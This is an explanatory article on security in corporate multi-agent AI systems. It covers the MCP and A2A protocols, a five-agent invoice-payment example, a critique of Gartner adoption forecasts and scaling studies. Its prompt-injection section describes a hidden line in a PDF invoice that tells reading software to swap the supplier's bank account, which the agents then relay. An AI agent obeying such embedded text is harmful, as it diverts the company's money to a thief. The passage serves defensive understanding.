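# Multi-agent AI systems in companies: how interactions between agents multiply, and what that means for security

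## What are multi-agent systems, and how do a company's agents communicate?

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that exchange messages, share stored information or hand work to one another. Companies build such systems for jobs with several stages, such as answering staff questions from internal databases, watching a network for intruders or paying suppliers. The security of these systems has become its own research field. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 197 works on it in *SoK* and argue that individually safe agents can fail when they work together.

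An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can act through tools. A language model alone only produces text. As Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, it suggests a list of steps, and a person carries them out one by one, opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the e-mail. Tool calls let software carry out these steps instead. The model writes the name of a function and the values to pass to it, in a fixed format. Ordinary software around the model reads that text, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then writes another tool call or a final answer. Only the surrounding software accesses the database or mail server directly, but it does so in response to the model's text, with whatever access rights the company has granted.

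Yang and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one with at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. The number of underlying models is irrelevant. Five agents with different instructions, tools and permissions still form a multi-agent system if they all run on the same model. A program that puts one question to three models and takes the majority answer is not a multi-agent system if all of this happens inside a single participant. This definition suits security work because two agents on the same model can hold very different access rights, and a check can fail at any transfer between them. Below, "interaction" means any transfer of a message, stored information, a decision or a permission from one agent to another.

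### Why companies divide the work

*Multiagent Systems*, a page for technology executives from the advisory firm Gartner, makes the usual case for specialisation, that each step of a process goes to the agent best suited to it and a company can reuse a proven agent in other processes. The page gives no measurements, and it also lists drawbacks, including more openings for attackers and errors that compound.

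Dividing the work also saves time. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a client that starts several related tasks and tracks each one independently, so a slow task doesn't have to hold up the others.

A company may also use agents from different vendors, such as one that comes with its accounting software and another from its bank, and neither supplier will disclose how its agent works. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that engineers in supply chains and finance had to write new integration code for every pairing of agents. The foundation hosts open standards for agents, so it has an interest in making this point, but Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) gives the same reason for common protocols. Microsoft (2026) promises developers that such a protocol lets them replace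 a local agent with a remote one without changing the code that calls it.

Separate permissions are the reason most relevant to security. The hosting service in Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (2026) gives each agent its own identity, so a company can grant rights agent by agent. An agent that reads mail from strangers then doesn't need permission to move money. But this protection depends on the barrier between that agent and the one that makes payments. If the mail-reading agent can get the paying agent to act on its word, it can in effect move money without having permission to do so.

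### An example: five agents that pay invoices

A manufacturer might use five agents to pay the supplier invoices it receives by e-mail. The orchestrator runs the process by dividing the task and assigning the parts to the other agents.

| Agent | Can read | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Messages from the other four agents | Open a case for each invoice and assign steps; it has no direct access to the mailbox, the supplier database or the bank |
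| Mail reader | The invoice mailbox, with attachments from any sender | Extract the supplier, amount, due date and account number; it cannot send mail |
| Supplier-record agent | The supplier database, with purchase orders and bank details | Add and change records in that database |
| Payment agent | Payment requests, supplier bank details and the company's bank balance | Make transfers from the company's account |
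| Reporting agent | Payment history and the supplier database | E-mail summaries to managers and to the company's outside accountant |

All five can also read and write a common case file, which holds notes on every open invoice.

Suppose a supplier called Norden Tools sends a routine invoice. The mail reader extracts the details and sends them to the orchestrator, which has the supplier-record agent check whether the invoice's account number matches the one on file. If it does, the orchestrator sends the payment agent an instruction to pay, and the reporting agent includes the transfer in its next summary. Only the mail reader takes in text directly from outside the company, and only the payment agent can move money. Most of the security questions about this system concern the agents and messages between those two.

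### Topologies, shared memory and delegation

The topology of a system is the pattern of which agents can communicate with each other. The invoice system is a star, with the orchestrator at the hub and the four other agents exchanging messages only with it. The manufacturer could instead have built a chain, in which the mail reader passes its findings to the supplier-record agent, which passes its verdict to the payment agent, and so on. In a mesh, every agent can write to every other, so the number of links grows much faster than in a star or chain as the company adds agents.

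Yang and colleagues note that topology determines how far an attacker's influence can spread and which agents become important intermediaries. In the star, every message passes through the orchestrator, so the company can put its checks in one place, but the orchestrator is also the most valuable agent for an attacker to control. In the chain, the payment agent sees only what the previous agent passes on, while in the mesh the mail reader can write to the payment agent directly.

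Agents can also interact through shared memory, which is stored information that several agents can read or write. In the invoice system, the case file connects all five agents, regardless of which ones exchange messages. A note that the mail reader writes on Monday can reach the payment agent on Friday without passing through the orchestrator. Yang and colleagues treat stored state as a separate kind of interaction from messages because it can bring back an influence after the original exchange has ended. A diagram of the invoice system that shows only the star would miss this route.

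Delegation means one agent asks another to act, with or without passing on permissions. The orchestrator has no access to the bank, but it can trigger a transfer by messaging the payment agent. It is hard to decide whether the payment agent should then use its own permissions, the orchestrator's or those of an employee in the accounts department, and the basic set-up doesn't specify which.

### From agent to tool: the Model Context Protocol

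Each tool call needs a connection between the software that runs the model and the system that does the work. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a single standard for these connections, replacing a separate connector for each data source. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host is the application that runs the model and enforces permissions. A server is a program that offers tools, such as a front end to the supplier database. A client is the component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server.

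Suppose the supplier-record agent has to look up Norden Tools' bank account. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the exchange runs as follows.

1. The client sends a request named `tools/list`. The server returns its tools, each with a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. One of them might be `get_supplier`, which takes a supplier's name.
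2. The model, which has these descriptions in its input, selects `get_supplier` and supplies the value "Norden Tools".
3. The client sends the choice to the server as a `tools/call` request.
4. The server queries the database and returns the record as text, as structured data or as both, with a flag that marks errors.
5. The client passes the result to the model, and the agent carries on with its task.

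By design, only the host has the full conversation history, and the server has no access to the other servers. This limits the information a malicious server can collect. It also gives the database front end little basis for judging why an agent requests an account number, or whether a stranger's e-mail prompted the request, so the host has to make that judgment.

The protocol does not require human approval. Under its wording, a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, while servers "must" meet requirements such as validating inputs and controlling access. A payment system can therefore run overnight with nobody watching and still follow the standard.

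### From agent to agent: the Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how one agent delegates work to another. Agents within one piece of software can pass messages through that software's own code, so A2A matters most where different teams or companies run the agents. For example, the manufacturer's bank might provide the payment agent and run it on the bank's own computers. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes the stages that a request to such an agent goes through.

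First the orchestrator's software fetches the payment agent's Agent Card, a file at a fixed location on the bank's web domain. The card lists the agent's skills, the connection types it supports and how to log in. The orchestrator then sends the payment agent a message. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a message as a collection of parts, each holding text, a file or structured data. Here the parts might be a sentence asking for payment, the invoice itself, and the amount and account number as separate fields.

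The payment agent can answer a simple request at once. For anything longer, it opens a task with its own identifier, and the task moves from "submitted" to "working". If the purchase order number is missing, the task pauses as "input required"; a separate pause state is used for missing authorisation. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and then accepts no further messages. While the task is running, the orchestrator can ask for its status at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the bank an address to notify. The task's output, here a payment confirmation, is called an "artifact".

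The orchestrator sees very little between the request and the artifact, because A2A assumes that the remote agent's tools, memory, model and plans stay hidden from whoever sends it work. This makes the protocol acceptable to vendors who guard their products, but it leaves the manufacturer with a list of task states when an investigator would want a list of the agent's actions.

The two protocols usually appear together. In Jones and Blount's restaurant example, a manager agent reads the kitchen's inventory through MCP and negotiates an urgent order with supplier agents through A2A. They add that the boundary between the protocols depends on the kind of interaction, not the code behind it, and that a simple A2A skill could also appear as an MCP tool. A company that counts its agent connections only from A2A traffic would therefore miss some.

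### Current versions and governance

Model Context Protocol (2026) released the current version of MCP, named 2026-07-28 after its date. This version removes the opening handshake and the session. Every request now carries its own version number and client details, so any copy of a server can answer it. A server that has to keep information between calls returns an identifier, which the model passes back in the next call. In November 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) updated the project's roadmap, moving the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027.

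A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable release, on 12 March 2026. Ghumare warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields, so results from security tests on early versions need rechecking before they are applied to current systems.

No single vendor owns either protocol any longer. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A in August. On 17 August 2026, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts. The foundation counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A, but this figure doesn't measure how many use it.

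### A system in production

The clearest named case of A2A in daily use is on phones. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, its operating system's assistant, and the agents inside individual apps. Celia can hand a long-running task to an app's agent, operate the app's interface through it, or ask it for recommendations. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect. Users can start a WeChat message or video call through Celia, and the exchange requires two authorisations. The foundation gives no figures on how many people use this or how often it fails.

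The pattern Microsoft describes inside companies looks more like the invoice system. An orchestrator checks whether a business user's request is within scope and delegates it to specialist agents. These agents query company data, run code in isolation and draw on confidential documents that may inform an answer but must not appear in it. Microsoft combined details from several customers and removed anything identifying, so the description shows a common design but is not evidence about any one deployment. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* (2026) covers a single deployment, a system that uses both protocols in the core of a telecom operator's 5G network, and claims that the system cut the average times to detect and respond to threats by 40%.

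### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it into a chat window, but can also hide it in a web page, an e-mail or a document that the agent will read. An attacker who hides the text this way doesn't need an account at the company. For example, an attacker could send the manufacturer a PDF invoice with a line in tiny white type instructing any software that reads it to replace the supplier's bank account number.

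The attack works because language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. In a conventional program, a developer can write a database query with a slot for the supplier's name, and the database will treat any text in that slot as a name, even if it looks like a command. A language model instead receives the company's instructions, the tool descriptions, the orchestrator's request and the contents of the invoice as one sequence of text, and computes its next words from the whole sequence. Developers label the parts and train models to give some of them priority, which lowers the odds of a successful attack, but this priority is a learned tendency that nothing in the model enforces.

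Free-text messages between agents make the problem harder. Suppose the mail reader summarises the doctored invoice as "Norden Tools has a new bank account; update the record before paying." The orchestrator receives this message from another agent inside the system, and it would look the same if the supplier had really changed banks. Yang and colleagues describe a general failure in which each exchange is valid on its own, but a summary or handover loses the origin, purpose or authority that a later decision depends on. Structured fields remove part of the risk, since a schema can block a sentence where the amount should be a number. However, a schema cannot verify that a well-formed account number belongs to Norden Tools, and a single free-text "notes" field can still carry the attacker's sentence.

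## Will most AI applications use several agents by 2028?

The forecast that 70% of AI apps will use multi-agent systems by 2028 comes from one sentence near the end of a press release. Gartner (2025) published the release on 11 June to announce a different prediction, that guardian agents would make up 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. Agentic AI is the industry's term for software built around agents, and guardian agents are AI systems that review, monitor or block what other agents do. Gartner cites the 70% forecast as a reason companies will need guardian agents.

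In the release, Gartner defines guardian agents and sorts them into three types, but it doesn't define an AI app or a multi-agent system. It also doesn't explain its method or give a current share for comparison. The only measurements come from a webinar poll on 19 May 2025. Of 147 chief information officers and other IT leaders, 24% had deployed fewer than a dozen agents and 4% more than a dozen, while half were still researching and experimenting. The published results don't show whether any of those agents worked together. Gartner refers its clients to a longer report, which may fill these gaps.

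Without definitions, nobody will be able to tell in 2028 whether the forecast came true. Suppose an accounting program has an optional feature in which one agent reads invoices and another checks them. The program might count as using a multi-agent system even if no customer turns the feature on. The total number of AI applications is just as unclear, since it could include every program with a chatbot or only programs that already contain agents.

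Gartner appears not to have publicly revised or explained the figure as of November 2026. Its later forecasts cover other things. Digital Commerce 360 reported from a Gartner conference in October 2025 that the firm expects organisations that use multi-agent AI for 80% of their customer-facing processes to outperform competitors by 2028. That forecast does not include how many organisations will do so. Gartner (2026) predicts that agents will outnumber salespeople ten to one by 2028, though fewer than 40% of salespeople will say that agents made them more productive. Gartner (2026) also expects over half of enterprises to stop paying for AI assistants by 2028.

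On its page for executives about multi-agent systems, Gartner predicts that 70% of these systems will use narrowly specialised agents by 2027. This figure is easily confused with the earlier 70%, but it covers only systems that already have several agents, so it doesn't show how common they are. The same page reports that client inquiries about multi-agent systems rose 1,445% between early 2024 and mid-2025, which is a measure of interest, not use.

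### Gartner's other forecasts

| Forecast | Share or number of what? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 70% use multi-agent systems | AI apps, undefined | 2028 |
| 40% contain task-specific agents | Enterprise applications | End of 2026 |
| One third combine agents with different skills | Agentic AI implementations | 2027 |
| 33% include agentic AI | Enterprise software applications | 2028 |
| Companies cancel over 40% | Agentic AI projects | End of 2027 |
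| Over 150,000 agents in use | An average Global Fortune 500 company | 2028 |

The percentages refer to different totals, so none of them can confirm the 70%, but they do limit what Gartner can mean by an AI app. Two weeks after the guardian-agent release, Gartner (2025) predicted that 33% of enterprise software applications would include agentic AI by 2028, up from under 1% in 2024. In August, Gartner (2025) predicted that most enterprise applications would have a built-in AI assistant by the end of that year. If every application with an assistant counted as an AI app, 70% of AI apps would be more than 35% of all enterprise applications (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35), which is above the 33% that Gartner expected to include agentic AI of any kind. So either Gartner defines an AI app more narrowly than an application with an assistant, or its forecasts contradict each other.

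The August forecast is also hard to reconcile with the one from June. In August, Gartner predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would contain task-specific agents by the end of 2026, while in June it predicted that 33% would include agentic AI by 2028. Gartner may have raised its estimate, or it may define task-specific agents more broadly than agentic AI. The body of the August release also weakens the headline's 40% to "up to 40%".

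Only the one-third forecast deals directly with agents that work together. It excludes software without agents and systems whose agents all have the same skills. Even so, going from a third of agentic implementations in 2027 to 70% of all AI apps in 2028 would be a very steep rise. Exame's *Agentes de IA chegarão a 40% dos aplicativos corporativos* (2026), published in late September, repeats both the 40% and the one-third forecasts unchanged.

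The predicted cancellations don't rule out the 70% forecast. If companies cancelled 40 of 100 agentic projects, 42 multi-agent systems among the remaining 60 would still make 70%. A bigger problem is "agent washing", Gartner's term for vendors renaming existing chatbots and automation tools as agents. In June 2025, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were real. Vendors could therefore reach much of the predicted 70% by relabelling their products without changing how the software works.

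### The estimate of 150,000 agents per company

The much-repeated figure of 150,000 agents per company also comes from a Gartner press release. On 28 April, Gartner (2026) predicted that the average Global Fortune 500 enterprise would be using over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The release gives no method. A Computerworld interview with Max Goss, the analyst who presented the forecast, describes the number as a ballpark figure drawn from several surveys and Gartner's own data (reposted on longform.social). Exame's *Gartner prevê explosão de agentes de IA nas empresas* (2026) repeated the number unchanged in late October.

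The forecast requires the number of agents to grow at least 10,000-fold in three years, or more than twentyfold every year. The fastest growth figure available for comparison is from Microsoft's 2026 Work Trend Index, which, according to Exame, recorded 15 times as many active agents in Microsoft 365 as a year earlier. At that rate, 15 agents would become about 50,000 in three years, a third of the number Gartner forecasts.

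The figure probably depends largely on what counts as an agent. Gartner is writing about "agent sprawl", in which employees build and share agents faster than the IT department can list them. A company with 100,000 employees would have 150,000 agents if employees had an average of 1.5 each. But if those agents only summarised their owners' e-mail, they would never interact. The estimate is a reason to keep an inventory of agents, but it doesn't show how many multi-agent systems there are.

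### How many companies use agents?

Survey results on agent use vary widely with the question asked. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees and found that 75% were piloting or deploying some form of agent, or had already deployed one. In Gartner's webinar poll from the same spring, only 28% had deployed any. The two samples differ, and the larger figure includes pilots. Only 15% of the application leaders were considering, piloting or deploying agents that work without human oversight.

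McKinsey's survey is newer and larger. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations, collected between 4 May and 8 June. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* adds that the respondents came from 97 countries and that McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's contribution to world GDP. McKinsey asked to what extent the respondent's organisation was using AI agents in each business function, and defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow".

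Among organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, the highest share for any single function, and 3% in manufacturing.

McKinsey's 40% is a share of companies, so it can't be compared with Gartner's 40%, which is a share of applications. A large company that runs one agent at scale in its help desk would count towards McKinsey's figure even if none of its other software had agents. It would count the same as a company with fifty agents that delegate work to each other. The survey is good evidence that large companies are using more agents, but it can't show how many of those agents interact.

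### How many agents interact?

The closest measurement comes from a survey of 1,050 IT leaders in the United States, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region by Salesforce, a business software company. Salesforce reported that organisations use an average of 12 agents and that 50% of agents run in isolation rather than as part of a multi-agent system. Computer Weekly dates the fieldwork to October and November 2025. Salesforce owns MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting systems, so it benefits if companies worry about disconnected agents. CIO Dive reports that respondents expect an average of 20 agents by 2027, which is far slower growth than Gartner expects.

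If half of a company's agents work with other agents, a much smaller share of its applications is multi-agent, because each of those applications uses at least two agents. If each isolated agent counts as one application, a company with the average 12 agents, six of them isolated, has six single-agent ones. If the other six agents form a single system, one application in seven (14%) is multi-agent. If they form three pairs, the share is three in nine (33%). For seven applications in ten to be multi-agent, those seven would need at least 14 agents, and the other three would have at most one each. At least 14 of 17 agents (82%) would then have to belong to multi-agent systems, assuming that no agent serves two applications.

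Data from actual use gives the forecast limited support. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), based on more than 20,000 customers of the company's data platform, reports that use of multi-agent systems grew by 327% between July and October 2025. But Databricks launched Supervisor Agent, its tool for building these systems, in July, so the growth is measured from close to zero. By October the tool accounted for 37% of the use of Agent Bricks, a Databricks product line with four types of agent. That share covers only one vendor's product, and Supervisor Agent can coordinate ordinary tools as well as other agents. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) also cautions that the data can't be projected to companies in general.

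Academic researchers found more restrained systems. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 practitioners, kept the answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed the teams behind another 20 deployments between April and November 2025. In 16 of those 20 deployments, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one system could explore freely, and its team confined it to an isolated test environment. Of the surveyed systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

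These results don't show how common multi-agent systems are. Pan and colleagues found that 59% of deployed systems used several models, but a single agent can use several models, and only 22 respondents answered the question. They also found that 92.5% of systems mainly served people and about 8% served other software, but those figures describe who receives the result, and the manufacturer's five invoice agents would also count as serving people. A fixed sequence can contain several agents too. The study does suggest that companies are a long way from having agents that freely find and recruit each other across the business. Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as estimates of how common each practice is.

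Cost may also slow adoption. Gartner lists unpredictable costs among the obstacles to multi-agent systems, and a fifth of respondents in the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues said operating costs were already limiting their organisation's use of AI. A majority of AI applications could still have several agents by 2028, especially if vendors build orchestrators into products that companies already own. The evidence published so far supports a forecast of growth, but not the specific figure of 70%.

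### Who benefits from the forecasts?

Gartner sells research and advice to executives who buy technology and to the companies that supply it. A forecast of fast, risky growth gives both groups a reason to become clients. The guardian-agent release ends by advertising a client report, a webinar and a security conference. Suppliers use the numbers in their marketing. CloudFuze's *150,000 Agents by 2028*, for example, moves from Gartner's estimate to the company's product for managing agents. Deloitte and McKinsey both sell advice on AI. Deloitte projects a market of up to $45 billion by 2030 if businesses get better at coordinating their agents.

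These interests don't make the forecasts wrong, and Gartner has also published predictions that its vendor clients won't like. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) announced that the supply of agentic AI exceeded demand and that a market correction was coming. According to Exame, it also expects that 40% of companies may downgrade or switch off autonomous agents by 2027 because incidents reveal failures of governance. Such warnings can also help Gartner sell advice. The stronger reason to give the 70% forecast little weight is that Gartner hasn't published any way to check it.

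### How much does the security argument depend on the 70%?

The share of AI applications elsewhere that use several agents matters very little to a company's security. The manufacturer's payment agent can send money to a thief by acting on a message from the mail-reading agent, whether that share is 7% or 70%. The company's risk depends on which of its agents can influence each other and what access they have, and it can examine both in its own systems.

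The figure matters more to insurers, regulators and others who make decisions about many companies at once. It also affects Gartner's case for guardian agents, because that market's size depends on how many companies have agents to guard. If the true share in 2028 is 20%, fewer companies will be exposed and the market will probably be smaller, but the companies in that 20% will be no safer.

A company's risk can change when other companies adopt agents. A manufacturer that runs only one agent becomes part of a multi-agent system once its bank or a supplier connects an agent to the manufacturer's.

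## How fast do interactions and errors grow as agents are added?

The same five agents can have four links or 320 possible delegation chains, depending on what one counts. Yang and colleagues distinguish six kinds of steps that matter for security, which they call interaction interfaces, and the invoice system contains all six.

- Admission: text, data or a new participant enters from outside, as when a supplier's e-mail arrives in the invoice mailbox.
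- Message transfer: one agent sends information to another, as when the mail reader sends an account number to the orchestrator.
- State propagation: an agent stores information that another agent uses later, as when the reporting agent reads a note that the mail reader left in the case file.
- Authority transfer and action: an agent delegates work or uses a privileged capability, as when the orchestrator tells the payment agent to pay and it makes the transfer.
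- Collective commitment: separate outputs become one decision, as when the account number on the invoice matches the one on file and the orchestrator approves the payment.
- Detection and intervention: a check observes the other steps and can stop them, as when the company holds large transfers until an employee has looked at them.

Admission grows with the number of outside senders, which can rise even if the number of agents stays at five. Detection and intervention act on the other steps. The remaining four steps transfer something between agents, and the formulas below count those transfers. Counting only entry points would miss much of the risk because, as Yang and colleagues point out, an input that is safe on arrival can become harmful when later interactions give it more reach, persistence or authority.

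### Counting links, groups and delegation chains

With n agents, a star has n − 1 links, one for each agent except the hub, and a chain has the same number. In a mesh, each agent links to the n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every link twice, so a mesh has n(n − 1)/2 links. Counting each direction separately gives n(n − 1) one-way channels. A security team may prefer that number because messages from the mail reader to the payment agent need stricter rules than the replies.

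Collective decisions can involve more than two agents. Each of the n agents is either in a group or outside it, so there are 2ⁿ possible groups. Excluding the empty group and the n groups with a single member leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more agents.

Order also matters in delegation, so n agents can form n!/(n − k)! different chains of k agents if no agent appears twice. Five agents can form 20 chains of two, 60 of three, 120 of four and 120 of five, or 320 in total.

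| What is counted | Formula | 5 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links in a star or chain | n − 1 | 4 | 9 | 49 |
| Links if each agent has four partners | 2n | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Links in a mesh | n(n − 1)/2 | 10 | 45 | 1,225 |
| One-way channels in a mesh | n(n − 1) | 20 | 90 | 2,450 |
| Groups of two or more agents | 2ⁿ − n − 1 | 26 | 1,013 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Delegation chains in a mesh | sum of n!/(n − k)! for k = 2 to n | 320 | 9,864,090 | about 8.3 × 10⁶⁴ |

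Most of the possible groups and delegation chains would never occur in practice. Their numbers matter mainly for testing. A company with ten fully connected agents can't test all 9.9 million possible delegation chains, so it has to restrict which chains can happen.

The invoice system's five agents form a star with four links, which allows 20 delegation chains, while a mesh of the same agents would allow 320. Eight of the star's chains run between the orchestrator and one other agent, and twelve connect two other agents through the orchestrator. But these 20 chains still connect every agent to every other, including the mail reader to the payment agent. A star of n agents always has n(n − 1) chains, so the number of indirect routes grows quadratically even though the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

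These counts leave out the routes through the case file. Each of the five agents can leave something there for the other four to read, which makes another 20 one-way routes. If the manufacturer added a sixth agent to look for fraud, it would add ten routes through the case file but only one line to a diagram of the message links.

### Is the growth really quadratic?

In a mesh, where every agent is linked to every other, the number of links grows quadratically. Doubling the agents roughly quadruples the links, so going from five agents to ten raises the number from 10 to 45. People often claim that interactions grow this way, but a mesh has the most direct links possible between pairs of agents, and few companies have any reason to build one.

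If each of n agents has a fixed number of partners, k, the system has nk/2 links, so doubling the agents doubles the links. At the scale Gartner forecasts for large companies, 150,000 agents would have about 11.2 billion links in a mesh, where every agent is linked to every other, but 300,000 if each had four partners. Which number a company comes closer to depends on how it designs the system, for instance whether it divides agents into groups.

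A message can travel far even when each agent has few links. In a system of 50 agents with four partners each, a message that every recipient forwards could reach the other 49 in as few as three steps. The amount of interaction has to be measured separately from the number of links, because a mesh might carry one message a day while a star carries thousands.

### How much work do more agents create?

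*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive measurements. The latest version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and an architecture. The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier, and six benchmarks covering financial analysis, web research, office tasks, software repair, command-line work and planning in the game Minecraft. The tools and task instructions stayed the same, and single agents got more rounds of reasoning to match the groups' total computing budget.

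The study compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs. In the independent design, three agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the decentralised design, three agents debated with one another over three rounds. In the centralised design, an orchestrator directed three agents for up to five rounds. The hybrid design combined an orchestrator with limited messages between the other agents.

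| Architecture | Average turns per task | Extra turns | Error amplification in traces | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

A turn is one step of reasoning and response by an agent. Kim and colleagues call the extra turns "coordination overhead" and sometimes describe the same percentages as extra messages or tokens, but the percentages follow exactly from the turn counts. The independent agents exchanged no messages, so their 58% overhead is duplicated work.

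The number of messages between agents varied much less. The decentralised, centralised and hybrid designs each used about 11 messages per task, estimated by multiplying the average number of messages per turn by the average number of turns. The hybrid's agents took far more turns without exchanging more messages.

Kim and colleagues fitted a power law to the number of turns:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

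Here T is the number of turns and n is the number of agents. The exponent of 1.724 falls between roughly proportional growth (an exponent of 1) and quadratic growth (an exponent of 2), so doubling a large group multiplies the turns by about 3.3. The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten.

The evidence for these predictions is weak. The main experiments used between one and four agents, and the number of agents changed together with the architecture, so the exponent combines the effect of adding agents with the effect of having them debate for several rounds. For three agents the formula gives about 24 turns, but independent agents took 11 and debating agents took 26. The fit also uses averages for each architecture, which hide most of the variation between tasks. The narrow confidence interval around the exponent, 1.685 to 1.763, doesn't account for any of these problems.

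### Is there a limit at three or four agents?

Kim and colleagues infer from the power law that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little capacity left for reasoning once a group exceeds three or four agents. Their smaller test with up to nine agents doesn't fit that inference well. Groups running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the centralised design showed diminishing returns beyond five.

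*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) gives stronger evidence against a fixed limit. It describes ScaleMAS, a system in which agents publish findings to a shared datastore and nobody assigns them jobs. Its performance kept improving up to 128 agents, while the comparison systems showed the usual diminishing or negative returns. The paper attributes those returns to agents reading without limit what the others write. The formulas above support this explanation. Total reading grows with n(n − 1) if every agent reads every other agent's output, but in proportion to n if each agent reads a fixed amount.

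ScaleMAS also tolerated a broken agent. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4% both alone and with an eighth agent that failed at every step. But the broken agent published nothing, so the others had nothing false to read. An agent that filled the shared datastore with plausible errors would be a much harder test, since every other agent could read them.

### When did more agents help?

Kim and colleagues found that using several agents instead of one lowered performance by only 0.3% on average across all benchmarks and architectures, but this average combines large gains and large losses. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate.

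| Task | Single agent | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
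| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis divides easily. One agent could search the news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, each step depended on the last. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A group of agents assigned the recipe to one member and the inventory to another, although all of them could already see the inventory, and used up its budget on messages about a job that needed only a few steps.

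Paying an invoice is closer to the Minecraft task, since the manufacturer shouldn't pay before it has checked the account number. It probably can't expect five agents to do this better than one. It splits the work to keep permissions separate, even though this takes extra turns.

*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a more sophisticated architecture brought no benefit, and could raise costs, when the underlying model was too weak for the task.

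### Which of these factors predicted performance?

To separate the factors, Kim and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how performance varies with each factor while the others stay fixed. It has 19 terms besides the baseline constant and explains about 37% of the variation in configurations that it hadn't been fitted to. Seven terms were significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05:

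- the model's general capability
- the number of tools
- the single agent's success rate on the task
- the single agent's success rate combined with the number of agents
- efficiency combined with the number of tools
- redundant work combined with the number of agents
- error amplification combined with the single agent's success rate

Once the regression accounted for the other factors, the number of agents had no significant effect on performance on its own (p = 0.487). Neither did the extra turns (p = 0.611), the density of messages (p = 0.585) or error amplification (p = 0.658). These are the most quoted numbers in the study. They may still harm performance, because the regression can hardly tell their effects apart. Kim and colleagues assigned each architecture one value for each of these measures and used it on all six benchmarks, which left only five distinct values per measure.

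Results from the same benchmark also resemble one another, so the 260 results provide less evidence than 260 independent ones would. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for this, two terms remained significant in their table, the single agent's success rate (p = 0.004) and its combination with error amplification (p = 0.030). One passage in the paper's text names only the first. After a separate correction for testing many terms at once, the significant terms were the number of tools, the single agent's success rate, and the combination of efficiency and tools.

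Kim and colleagues say their most robust finding is that adding agents brings little benefit once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The term they cite for this, the single agent's success rate, has a positive coefficient (0.250), which shows only that performance was higher on tasks that single agents often solved. This limit appears in a different term, which combines that success rate with the number of agents (−0.236). That term was no longer statistically significant after either correction (p = 0.105 and p = 0.084).

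The ceiling may still be real. On software repair and command-line work, the 45% rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, although each success rate was based on only 20 tasks. The regression also correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, but it did worse with newer models. On web research, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid design would be best for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash.

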